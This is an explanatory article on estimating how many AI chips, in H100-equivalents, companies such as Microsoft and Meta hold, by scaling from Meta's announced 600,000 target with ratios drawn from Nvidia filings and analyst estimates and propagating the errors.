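# Estimating rivals' AI compute holdings from public disclosures and proportional scaling

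## What is being estimated, and what companies disclose

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models, and the largest technology companies install them in data centers by the hundred thousand. Most come from the American firm Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPU and Trainium. A company's *fleet* is all the AI chips it owns or, in some estimates, all those it uses. The fleet's size limits how large a model the company can train and how many users it can serve. Few companies publish that size, so outsiders estimate it. One common method is *proportional scaling*, which multiplies a figure that one company has stated about itself by the ratio of a rival's spending to that company's, or by the same ratio for another quantity available for both.

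Companies report their finances in dollars and seldom disclose how many chips they have. The *hyperscalers*, the largest data-center companies (here Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), report their *capital expenditure*, their spending on buildings, servers, chips and other long-lived assets. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on the AI industry, notes in its methodology for estimating ownership that these companies do not say how much of that spending goes to AI chips. Google also does not publish its TPU volumes, so Epoch AI estimates them from the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom.

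The AI labs disclose just as little. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a 2026 audit, found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which hardware trained which model, or how it divides training among chip providers. But OpenAI is the only leading lab to have published its total capacity over several years, in gigawatts of electricity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

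People estimate the undisclosed figures for different purposes. Epoch AI writes for researchers, policymakers and the general public, and warns against using its ownership figures for financial analysis. Forecasters need a starting point for their projections. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects the world's stock of AI computing power to the end of 2027 and then divides it among owners and users. Investment analysts care about the revenue that capacity can bring in. 22V Research (2026) used Anthropic's announced deals to estimate that the company's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Other estimates come from individuals who simply wanted to know how much computing power each company had. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a late 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives its own figures because a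 search turned up no consistent ones.

### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts alone are a poor measure of computing power, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. It estimates that the total computing power shipped doubled over the same period, because a larger share of the chips were of a more powerful type.

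Estimators therefore convert everything into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), after the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares peak arithmetic speeds:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

The seventh-generation TPU (TPUv7) performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 1,299 trillion for Amazon's Trainium2, so a Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2s by early 2026, equal to roughly 920,000 H100e.

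These speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Using sixteen digits is more precise but slower. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds for chips that support them and 16-bit speeds for those that don't, and this choice can change the result substantially. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that matches its 16-bit speed but has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100 if both are measured at 16 bits, and as half of one if it is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed.

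Even for a single product, estimators use different ratios. The LessWrong post counted a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as 2.2 H100s. Epoch AI uses 2.53 for the chip's more common form, the GB200, which has a somewhat higher rated speed. An order for 400,000 GB200s therefore converts to 880,000 H100e at the first ratio and just over a million at the second. Companies that quote the unit do not always explain how they calculated it. Tesla, for example, told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training but did not give its conversion method.

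Peak speed also leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast data moves in and out of it, and how well the software works, so Epoch AI calls its conversions approximate and most accurate for training. They can be well off for running finished models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. This distortion hardly matters when comparing two companies that buy the same Nvidia chips in the same years, because it applies to both, but it matters a good deal when one company relies on chips of its own design.

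### Ordered, owned, operating, used

A headline saying that a company "has" so many chips can refer to any of four quantities.

Orders are the loosest measure of a company's compute holdings. By August 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion, and by January 2025 four hyperscalers had each ordered $10 billion or more of Blackwell systems. Buyers then cancelled or postponed some of those orders after the server racks overheated.

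Epoch AI defines ownership loosely. It generally counts a chip as owned once the supplier books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the first buyer. That buyer is often a company that assembles servers, so the eventual owner may still be waiting for the chip. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, and may attribute all the chips in a data center to a technology company that shares it with outside investors.

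Chips have to be installed and powered before they can run, and the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center is the *deployment lag*. When sales are growing fast, even a short lag means that many of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Nobody has good data on which lag is closer to the real one.

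The computing power a lab uses also differs from what it or its parent company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's chips. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips appear under SpaceX in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users. Both tables are correct, but adding a figure from one to a figure from the other may count the same chips twice. A table of users may also overstate what a lab uses, since some of the chips it rents may sit idle.

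### What the public figures measure

Some of the raw material comes from the companies, some from market researchers such as Omdia, and some from leaks.

| Public figure | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target | Meta's aim of 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024 | What a company intends to hold on a future date |
| Supplier's filing | Nvidia's statement that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-center revenue | Dollars of equipment that the supplier delivered in a quarter |
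| Capital expenditure | Oracle's $35 billion or so in the year to November 2025 | Dollars spent on all long-lived assets, for AI or not |
| Analysts' shipment count | Omdia's 485,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft in 2024 | One firm's estimate of the chips a buyer acquired in a year |
| Power capacity | OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | Electricity that the data centers can draw on a given date |
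| Leaked spending | Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025 | The bill for rented computing over a year |

Compute holdings and power capacity are *stocks*, amounts that a company has on a given date. Revenue, capital expenditure, shipments and rent are *flows*, amounts measured over a period. Many errors in these estimates come from confusing the two.

Nvidia's filings are the most informative of these sources and the easiest to misread. In 2024 many outlets reported that four customers accounted for 46% of Nvidia's revenue, and readers could easily assume those four were the hyperscalers. As the LessWrong post points out, the figure covers direct customers, which are mostly middlemen such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers. Companies that get their chips through these middlemen are *indirect customers*. Nvidia has to disclose any customer that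 accounts for more than 10% of its revenue, but it can only estimate this share for indirect customers, and it can leave out customers below the threshold. Its fiscal year also ends in January, so "fiscal 2025" is mostly calendar 2024.

Capital expenditure is a tolerable proxy for compute if a company buys its chips, but a very poor one if it rents them. Amazon's total includes warehouses, while Anthropic's leaves out nearly everything relevant to its compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

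For a company that rents its chips, spending on computing is the better guide. Until recently, estimates of that spending relied on leaks. Anthropic's filing for a share sale has since disclosed much larger sums, including plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's actual spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Converting such a sum into a number of chips still requires a rental price and a guess at how spending rose within the period.

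Power figures don't depend on prices, but they may refer either to *IT power*, which is what the computing equipment draws, or to the power drawn by the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is most likely IT power. If it is the whole building's power, the computing equipment draws 1.9 gigawatts divided by a factor between 1.1 and 1.7.

### The formula and what it assumes

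Proportional scaling fits on one line:

rival's fleet = anchor × (rival's quantity ÷ anchor company's quantity)

The *anchor* is one company's stated or well-supported fleet size, and the fraction in brackets is the *scaling ratio*. The LessWrong post used Meta's 600,000 as its anchor. Shares of Nvidia's revenue suggested that Microsoft had 25% to 50% more, so the post estimated Microsoft's fleet at 750,000 to 900,000.

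Scaling from Meta has the advantage of not requiring a price per chip, provided that both companies paid about the same. Converting Microsoft's spending directly into chips does require one, and published estimates of the H100's price in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. That range alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of two.

That proviso is one of three assumptions in the formula. The most obvious is that the anchor is correct. Any error in the anchor produces the same percentage error in every estimate scaled from it. If Meta had ended 2024 with 500,000 H100e, every fleet scaled from 600,000 would be 20% too high, even if the ratio were correct. Meta never confirmed whether it had reached its target.

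The formula is also accurate only if a dollar or a megawatt provides the same computing power at both companies. For megawatts, this can be far from true even when both companies use only Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 uses 1,453 watts of IT power, while a GB200 uses 2,090 watts and is 2.53 times as fast. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e in a data center full of H100s and about 1,210 in one full of GB200s. Scaling by megawatts from a company with only H100s to a rival with only GB200s would underestimate the rival's computing power by more than 40%. Scaling by dollars has the same problem when one company buys from Nvidia and the other has chips made to its own design, because the second company doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

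Finally, the anchor and both halves of the ratio have to cover the same dates and the same scope. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, two figures for the same fleet taken three months apart would differ by about a third. Scopes differ when, for example, one company's number covers everything it owns and the other's covers only what its AI lab uses.

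A subtler mismatch arises when a stock is scaled by a flow, such as when Meta's total holdings are scaled using shares of a single year's Nvidia sales. Strictly, this works only if Meta's and the rival's earlier purchases were in the same ratio. Rapid growth reduces the error. If a fleet triples in a year, two-thirds of it arrived during that year, so older purchases carry little weight.

The ranges around these estimates mean different things. Epoch AI runs its models many times with randomly drawn inputs and reports a *90% interval*, a range that it gives a 90% chance of containing the true value. The LessWrong post's range of 750,000 to 900,000 is looser. Its author says such ranges show where a plausible best guess might land and did not try to construct confidence intervals, so the true figure could fall outside the range even if the arithmetic is correct.

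## Microsoft's fleet estimated from Meta's 600,000-chip target

The November 2024 LessWrong post's estimate of 750,000 to 900,000 H100e for Microsoft comes from multiplying Meta's 600,000 by 1.25 and by 1.5. The 600,000 was a target Meta set eleven months ahead, not a measurement, and the multipliers weren't measured either; the post doesn't show the division that produced them. Judging the estimate requires checking what Meta announced and what Nvidia disclosed about its customers.

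### What Meta announced

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the target in an Instagram video in January 2024. He said that by the end of the year Meta was "going to have around 350,000 Nvidia H100s", or around 600,000 H100 equivalents including its other AI chips (GPUs) (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). On an earnings call about two weeks later, Meta (2024) repeated both figures as what "we'll have" at year-end. In March, on its engineering blog, Meta (2024) described the 350,000 H100s as part of a "portfolio" equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s.

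All three versions give Meta's total holdings on a date, but some readers took the 350,000 to be purchases planned for 2024. TechPowerUp's *Meta Will Acquire 350,000 H100 GPUs* (2024), for example, added 350,000 new H100s to existing chips equivalent to another 250,000. In its ownership methodology, Epoch AI similarly assumes that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers (the chip generation that includes the H100) in 2024. A summary of The Verge's *Mark Zuckerberg’s new goal is creating artificial general intelligence* (2024) also gives 340,000, but as the number of H100s Meta would own by the end of the year.

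The two readings imply very different purchases in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta had already bought about 150,000 of these chips in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. If 350,000 was the total, Meta needed only about 200,000 more in 2024, or roughly 7% of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold that year. Epoch AI's own reading gives 12.5%. Omdia later counted 224,000 chips for 2024, which brings the two-year sum to 374,000 and fits well with 350,000 being the total.

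The LessWrong author read the announcement correctly and rejected another source's figure of 500,000 H100s as a probable misreading of it. That figure may have come from adding 350,000 supposed purchases to the 150,000 from 2023.

Meta never itemized the other 250,000 H100e. The LessWrong estimate assumes that most of it would be H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, plus some Blackwells arriving in the last quarter. This is possible but doesn't fit the timing very well, because Zuckerberg spoke two months before Nvidia unveiled Blackwell. Reports from that week mention different chips. An excerpt from the Verge interview on the Lifeboat Foundation's site refers to A100s, the generation before the H100, and "other AI chips". Tom's Hardware adds AMD's MI300.

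A100s can hardly have made up the whole difference. The LessWrong post counts an H100 as about 2.25 A100s, so 250,000 H100e would take more than 560,000 A100s, or nearly 800,000 going by peak speeds. The A100 cluster mentioned on Meta's engineering blog had 16,000. The difference was most likely a mixture of A100s, AMD chips and whatever newer Nvidia products Meta expected during the year, in proportions that nobody outside the company knows.

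The mix of Nvidia and AMD chips doesn't change the 600,000 figure, but it does affect the scaling, because a company's share of Nvidia's sales doesn't show how many AMD chips it has. Epoch AI cites an Omdia estimate that in 2024 Meta bought about half of all MI300Xs, AMD's main AI chip, and Microsoft bought about 30%. Multiplying Meta's entire fleet by 1.25 or more therefore implies that Microsoft had more AMD chips than Meta, when it probably had fewer, so the estimate for Microsoft is too high.

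### Whether Meta reached 600,000

Meta hasn't said, and the relevant public remarks don't settle the question. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Zuckerberg in 2024 that Meta had more than 600,000 H100s, according to TweakTown's *Meta nearly finished with 100,000+ NVIDIA H100 AI GPU cluster*. Zuckerberg answered only that Meta were "good customers". But the year wasn't over, and Huang had left out the word "equivalents", which makes a mixed fleet sound like a much larger purchase from Nvidia.

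In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced a new target of more than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of that year, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The new target counted chips of any kind, so nobody could calculate the old target from it.

In August 2025 Wes Bland, a research scientist at Meta, told a conference that the company's fleet exceeded 600,000 H100e, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Interconnects* (2025). This is good evidence that Meta eventually reached its target, but not that it did so by December 2024. The number was probably out of date when Bland gave it, since Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e by the end of 2025.

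The best evidence is Epoch AI's later estimate of Meta's fleet at the end of 2024. Epoch AI based it on estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's sales and Meta's share of each, so it doesn't use Meta's target as an input.

| What is counted at the end of 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Against 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips that Meta owned | 603,000 | 448,000 to 804,000 | Almost equal |
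| AMD chips that Meta owned | 220,000 | 152,000 to 320,000 | |
| All chips that Meta owned | 829,000 | 658,000 to 1.05 million | 38% above |
| All chips that Meta had running | 562,000 | 368,000 to 778,000 | 6% below |

(The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third because each figure is the midpoint of its own set of simulations.)

The last row is much lower because Meta was buying chips so quickly. Epoch AI assumes that the chips running on a given date are those the company owned one deployment lag earlier, and its central estimate of that lag is one quarter. Meta's holdings grew so much in the last quarter of 2024 that the fleet it owned at the start of the quarter was only 68% of its year-end fleet. With a lag of half a quarter, about 84% of the year-end fleet would have been running, and with a lag of two quarters, a little under half.

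Whether Meta met its target depends on what Zuckerberg meant by "have". If he meant chips that Meta owned, it almost certainly did, because even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval is above 600,000. If he meant chips at work in data centers, Meta was slightly more likely to have missed the target than met it. Meta's engineers presented the target as part of an "infrastructure build-out", which suggests chips in use, but the wording is too loose to be strong evidence.

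Epoch AI points out that its estimate of 603,000 Nvidia chips matches Meta's forecast. The match is only rough, because the forecast covered all of Meta's GPUs and the estimate leaves out AMD's. The AMD figure is the least certain in the table, though, because it depends heavily on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought half of AMD's main AI chips, which Epoch AI doubts and treats as a high-end figure. Elsewhere in the same documentation, Epoch AI puts Meta's total holdings at "over 700k".

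Meta's 600,000 was therefore a decent basis for estimating how many chips Microsoft had in operation, but a low one for estimating how many it owned. The LessWrong post aimed to estimate how much computing power each company would "have access to", which is closer to chips in operation. The range of 750,000 to 900,000 is probably too low as a count of chips Microsoft owned, because the Meta figure it was scaled from was probably more than a quarter too small for that purpose.

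### The unnamed customers in Nvidia's filings

The ratio of Microsoft's purchases to Meta's comes partly from Nvidia's reports to investors, which give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. Press coverage from August 2024 shows how readers connected the 46% figure with the big technology companies. Fortune (2024) described Nvidia's business as concentrated among large customers like Meta just before reporting the figure, and Quartz reported the figure and then listed the likely top buyers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla.

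The filing doesn't support that connection. Nvidia lists the four shares (14%, 11%, 11% and 10%) in a table of *direct* customers, and counts cloud providers and consumer internet companies among its indirect customers. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's 10Q filing sets off customer guessing game* (2024) had explained the distinction three months earlier.

A direct customer's share is weak evidence of who ends up with the chips, because one server maker can supply several cloud companies and one cloud company can buy from several server makers. For example, in a more recent filing that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from customers based in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

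Nvidia notes, however, that some customers buy chips directly and then build them into servers themselves or have a contractor do it. A hyperscaler could therefore be among the direct customers, and we can't rule this out for any of the four from the table alone.

The 46% was also for a single quarter. Over the first half of the fiscal year, only three direct customers reached 10%, and together they made up 34%.

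A careless reader could still have reached a plausible estimate for Microsoft by assuming that Microsoft was the 14% customer and Meta was one of those at 10% or 11%. The ratio would then be between 1.27 and 1.4, which puts Microsoft's fleet between 764,000 and 840,000 H100e, well within the LessWrong range. The LessWrong author explicitly warned against this reading and didn't use it. The agreement is a coincidence, and a reason not to treat a plausible total as evidence that the inputs were right.

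### How Microsoft became the likely largest buyer

The useful disclosures are about indirect customers. Nvidia reported that one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of its total revenue in fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024. Nvidia's *2024 annual report* (2024) lists that revenue as $60.9 billion, so the customer spent about $11.6 billion.

The LessWrong author concluded that this was Microsoft. It has one of the largest public clouds, it supplied OpenAI's computing power, and unlike Google it had no large stock of its own AI chips. It also seemed to have a privileged relationship with Nvidia, and was apparently the first company to receive Blackwell chips. Later reporting supports this circumstantial inference. Epoch AI cites an article in the technology publication The Information, whose sources at Nvidia said that Microsoft was the company's biggest customer in 2024.

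Nvidia disclosed no second indirect customer above the 10% threshold for fiscal 2024, so Meta must have spent less than about $6.1 billion, which is little more than half of Microsoft's total. But Omdia counted 150,000 H100s shipped to each company in 2023.

These two pieces of evidence are hard to reconcile. Even at $40,000 each, the top of the published price range, 150,000 H100s would have cost $6 billion. Microsoft would have had to spend almost as much again on networking equipment and other chips to reach $11.6 billion. The LessWrong author noticed the conflict and acknowledged that the filings might contain measurement errors. That suspicion is reasonable, because Nvidia estimates its figures for indirect customers from order information, product specifications and its own sales data.

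### The ratio of 1.25 to 1.5

For 2024, the LessWrong author put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue at 13%, citing Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended in July 2024. This appears to be a mistake, because the 13% in that report is a comparison figure from the year before. Nvidia states that one customer represented 17% of revenue in the second quarter and 13% in the first half "of fiscal year 2024", and the first half of fiscal 2024 ended in July 2023.

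The 13% half-year figure may not refer to Microsoft. Nvidia gives it just below the table of direct customers and omits the word "estimated", which it normally attaches to figures for indirect customers. Quartz later reported from another Nvidia filing that a direct customer had accounted for 13% of revenue in all of fiscal 2024, so the half-year figure could well have been a server maker's share too.

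Journalists have also had trouble with this feature of the filings. RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2*, published a year later, reports two customers with 23% and 16% of quarterly revenue and "four additional customers" with 14%, 11%, 11% and 10%. The last four figures are the shares from July 2024. The outlet probably read the previous year's column as part of the current one, since otherwise six customers would have accounted for 85% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

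Without the 13%, we can infer much less about 2024 from the filings. One indirect customer accounted for at least 10% of revenue in the first half of the fiscal year and over the first nine months. A second reached 10% in the July quarter but not over the half-year. If the first customer was Microsoft, Microsoft bought more than Meta, but we can't tell from the filings how much more.

The post lists other evidence, and it points in several directions:

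- Omdia's equal shipments for 2023 give a ratio of 1.
- An undated Bloomberg estimate, with Microsoft at 15% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta at 13%, gives 1.15.
- The misdated 13%, set against a Meta share below the 10% threshold, gives at least 1.3.
- The 19% for fiscal 2024, set against the same threshold, gives at least 1.9.

None of these produces 1.25 to 1.5 by itself. The range looks like a compromise among them, weighted toward 2024. It was a reasonable judgment on the evidence the author had, but it wasn't a calculation, and one of the figures behind it belongs to the wrong year. The Bloomberg pair also conflicts with Nvidia's disclosures. If Meta had accounted for 13% of revenue over the first nine months of fiscal 2025, Nvidia should have disclosed a second large indirect customer for that period, but it reported only one.

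The post also allows a rough check that doesn't involve Meta. It estimates that Nvidia produced about 1 million H100e in 2023 and 4 million in 2024, with an upper bound of 5 million. Taking 19% of the 2023 output and 13% of the 2024 output gives Microsoft 190,000 + 520,000 = 710,000 H100e, or 840,000 at the upper bound. That agrees fairly well with the estimate of 750,000 to 900,000, but it relies on the same doubtful 13%. If we assume only that Microsoft's 2024 share was at least 10%, the central figure falls to a minimum of 590,000, slightly less than Meta's target.

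### Agreement with Epoch AI

After writing the post, the LessWrong author found that Epoch AI had already published estimates for 2024, which mostly agreed with the post's. The author warned against treating this as confirmation, because both had probably used much of the same evidence. Josh You of Epoch AI had also commented on a draft of the post.

The warning still applies to Epoch AI's more recent work. Its ownership model is far more elaborate than the LessWrong calculation, and it checks the total against Nvidia's statements about hyperscalers as a group. But it divides the 2024 total among individual companies mainly using estimates from Bloomberg and Omdia, whose earlier figures the LessWrong author had consulted. If either firm consistently overstates Microsoft's purchases relative to Meta's, both estimates of Microsoft's fleet will be too high, yet still consistent with each other.

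## How the Microsoft estimate changes with its inputs

If Meta's fleet is held at 600,000 H100e, published comparisons of the two companies imply that Microsoft had between 600,000 and 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2024. The LessWrong post's estimate of 750,000 to 900,000 covers about a fifth of that range. The post couldn't have used the two highest Microsoft-to-Meta ratios, because analysts produced them after it appeared.

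### The published ratios

Nearly all the ratios come from Omdia and Bloomberg. Omdia estimates chip counts from companies' capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain information, according to a Financial Times article carried by the NZ Herald. Bloomberg's analysts estimate each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI lists two rounds of their figures, one from August 2024 and one running through January 2025, and the LessWrong post quoted a third, undated round.

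| Estimate | What it compares | Microsoft | Meta | Ratio | Microsoft's fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2023 | H100s shipped | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1.00 | 600,000 |
| Bloomberg, undated | Share of Nvidia's revenue | 15% | 13% | 1.15 | 690,000 |
| Bloomberg, August 2024 | Share of Nvidia's revenue | 19% | 10% | 1.90 | 1.14 million |
| Bloomberg, January 2025 | Share of Nvidia's revenue | 19% | 9.3% | 2.04 | 1.23 million |
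| Omdia, 2024 | Hoppers bought | 485,000 | 224,000 | 2.17 | 1.30 million |

The ratios differ mostly because they cover different years. By Omdia's count, Microsoft's purchases more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, while Meta's grew by about half, so ratios of 1 and 2.17 could both be right for their respective years. The undated Bloomberg figures deserve the least weight because the 13% for Meta is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own disclosures.

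The estimate is the same whether the shares are of Nvidia's total revenue or its data-center revenue, as long as both companies' shares use the same base. Epoch AI averages the analysts' figures to get 19% of total revenue for Microsoft and 9.5% for Meta, then divides both by 88%, the data-center portion of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, to get 21% and 11%. The ratio is 2 in both cases, although the rounded percentages give 1.9. Mixing the bases causes an error. For example, dividing Microsoft's 21% of data-center revenue by Meta's 9.3% of total revenue gives a ratio of 2.26 and a fleet of 1.35 million, a tenth more than the estimate from Bloomberg's figures.

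Dollars and chip counts could give different Microsoft-to-Meta ratios if one company paid less per chip. Epoch AI cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do, but Microsoft and Meta are both hyperscalers, so the discount should roughly cancel. Omdia's 2024 ratio, from chip counts, is only 6% above Bloomberg's latest, from dollars. Microsoft might have paid slightly less per chip than Meta, but the gap might also arise because Omdia counts only Hoppers, while Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and the first Blackwells.

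Omdia's ratio is probably more reliable than its counts. Fortune (2024) reported the counts on December 19, before the year was over, and Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is well below Epoch's, perhaps because Omdia's covers only part of the year. If Omdia missed some chips, both companies' counts would be too low, but the ratio would change only if one company bought a disproportionate share of the missing chips.

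Bloomberg and Omdia agree on a Microsoft-to-Meta ratio of about 2, which is fairly good evidence for 2024 but not conclusive, since both firms could be relying on the same public spending figures. For 2025, Epoch AI's rough calculation from capital expenditure attributes 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft and 11% to Meta, a ratio of 1.6.

### Counting AMD's chips

Meta's 600,000 also included AMD chips, which these ratios leave out. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 MI300s in 2024 and Microsoft bought 96,000. Adding these to their Hopper purchases gives Microsoft 581,000 chips and Meta 397,000. This lowers the ratio of Microsoft's chips to Meta's from 2.17 to 1.46, and the estimate for Microsoft from 1.30 million to 880,000 H100e.

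Converting the AMD chips to H100e lowers the estimate slightly further. An MI300 has roughly 1.3 times the peak speed of an H100, which reduces the ratio to 1.36 and Microsoft's fleet to about 815,000 H100e. Both results are within the LessWrong range.

A ratio that includes AMD matches the anchor better, but it depends heavily on Omdia's AMD figures. Epoch AI doubts those figures because they imply that two customers bought about 80% of the supply of AMD's main AI chip. If Meta bought only half as many MI300s as Omdia thinks and the other counts are right, the simple chip ratio goes back up to 1.87 and the estimate of Microsoft's fleet to 1.12 million.

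### Purchases in one year and total holdings

The calculations so far multiply everything Meta held by a ratio of purchases, and for most of the ratios those purchases are from a single year. A better method applies the ratio only to what Meta added during that year:

rival's fleet = rival's starting stock + purchase ratio × (anchor − anchor company's starting stock)

Suppose Microsoft and Meta each held 150,000 H100e at the end of 2023, matching Omdia's shipment figures for that year. Meta then had to add 450,000 to reach 600,000. If Microsoft bought twice as many as Meta in 2024, it added 900,000 and ended the year with 1.05 million. Doubling Meta's total fleet instead gives 1.2 million, because it also doubles the 150,000 that each company started with.

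When the starting stocks are equal, the error is that stock multiplied by (purchase ratio − 1), so the correction matters most for the highest ratios. It lowers the estimate based on Omdia's 2024 Hopper count from 1.30 million to 1.12 million, and the one based on Bloomberg's latest shares from 1.23 million to 1.07 million. It lowers the estimate based on the undated Bloomberg pair by only about 20,000.

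It is doubtful that Microsoft and Meta started 2024 with equal holdings, because Nvidia's filing for fiscal 2024 implied a Microsoft-to-Meta purchase ratio of at least 1.9. If Microsoft had started the year with 300,000 H100e and Meta with 150,000, a purchase ratio of 2 would give Microsoft 300,000 + 900,000 = 1.2 million, the same as simple scaling. Epoch AI's model is closer to this assumption because it extends the analysts' later shares back to 2023, with more uncertainty.

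The starting figure of 150,000 is also too low, because it leaves out the A100s and other chips that both companies already had. With equal starting stocks of 250,000 H100e, a purchase ratio of 2 would give Microsoft 950,000. So at that ratio, uncertainty about the companies' stocks at the end of 2023 can change the estimate by as much as 250,000, far more than the choice between Bloomberg's latest ratio and Omdia's.

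If we accept Omdia's figures throughout, with equal shipments in 2023 and AMD's chips included in 2024, the corrected estimate is between 760,000 and 810,000. So careful scaling from 600,000 gives roughly the LessWrong range. To get the estimates in the upper half of the table, we have to either leave out AMD's chips or doubt Omdia's figures for them.

### How errors combine

Each input to the estimate is uncertain by some percentage, and the inputs are multiplied or divided:

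Microsoft's fleet = anchor × Microsoft's share ÷ Meta's share

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

ln(fleet) = ln(anchor) + ln(Microsoft's share) − ln(Meta's share)

When errors are independent, their variances add. The minus sign makes no difference, because variances are squares. Call an input "good to a factor of f" if its 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by f to the estimate multiplied by f. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the factor for the result is given by:

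ln(f) = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²]

For example, if the anchor is accurate to within a factor of 1.15 and each of the two shares to within a factor of 1.25, the three natural logarithms are 0.140, 0.223 and 0.223. The sum of their squares is 0.119, and its square root is 0.345, which corresponds to a factor of 1.41. The middle of the LessWrong range, 825,000, then has a 90% interval of roughly 585,000 to 1.17 million. The estimate would be off by the product of the three factors, 1.80, only if all three inputs were at the edge of their intervals and all three errors shifted the estimate in the same direction.

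The formula squares the errors, so the largest ones contribute most of the total. In this example, the two shares account for 84% of the variance, and knowing the anchor perfectly would reduce the overall factor only from 1.41 to 1.37.

But a factor of 1.25 for each share looks too optimistic. The midpoint of 825,000 implies a ratio of 1.375, and if each share is accurate to within a factor of 1.25, the 90% interval for that ratio is about 1.00 to 1.89. The three highest ratios in the table are all above 1.89, although the August 2024 ratio is only just above it.

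*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) allowed for larger errors in its estimates of holdings up to mid-2024. The inputs Epoch AI published with it attribute between 12% and 25% of Nvidia's revenue to the largest buyer, almost certainly Microsoft, and between 7.5% and 15% to the next, presumably Meta. Those shares are uncertain by factors of about 1.44 and 1.41. Combined with the same anchor, they give an overall uncertainty factor of 1.69 and a range of 490,000 to 1.39 million. This range includes every estimate in the table and also allows for Microsoft having fewer chips than Meta.

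The formula holds only if errors in Microsoft's and Meta's shares are unrelated, which is unlikely when the same analysts estimate both. If they use too high a price per server, both shares will be too high, and much of the error will cancel when one is divided by the other. But analysts may also fit the shares to a known total, such as the portion of Nvidia's revenue that it attributes to hyperscalers. Overestimating Microsoft's share then leaves too little for the others, possibly including Meta, and the errors reinforce each other.

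With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the sum under the square root gains another term, −2ρ × ln f₂ × ln f₃. For the same example, the results are:

| Correlation between the errors in the shares | Overall factor | Range for Microsoft (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.51 | 550,000 to 1.24 million |
| 0 | 1.41 | 585,000 to 1.17 million |
| +0.5 | 1.30 | 635,000 to 1.07 million |
| +1 | 1.15 | 720,000 to 950,000 |

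The right correlation is unknown, and even its sign is debatable. A value of +0.5 would be a reasonable guess for two figures from the same source. Epoch AI's model of Anthropic's computing uses that value for two annual spending figures reported by one publication.

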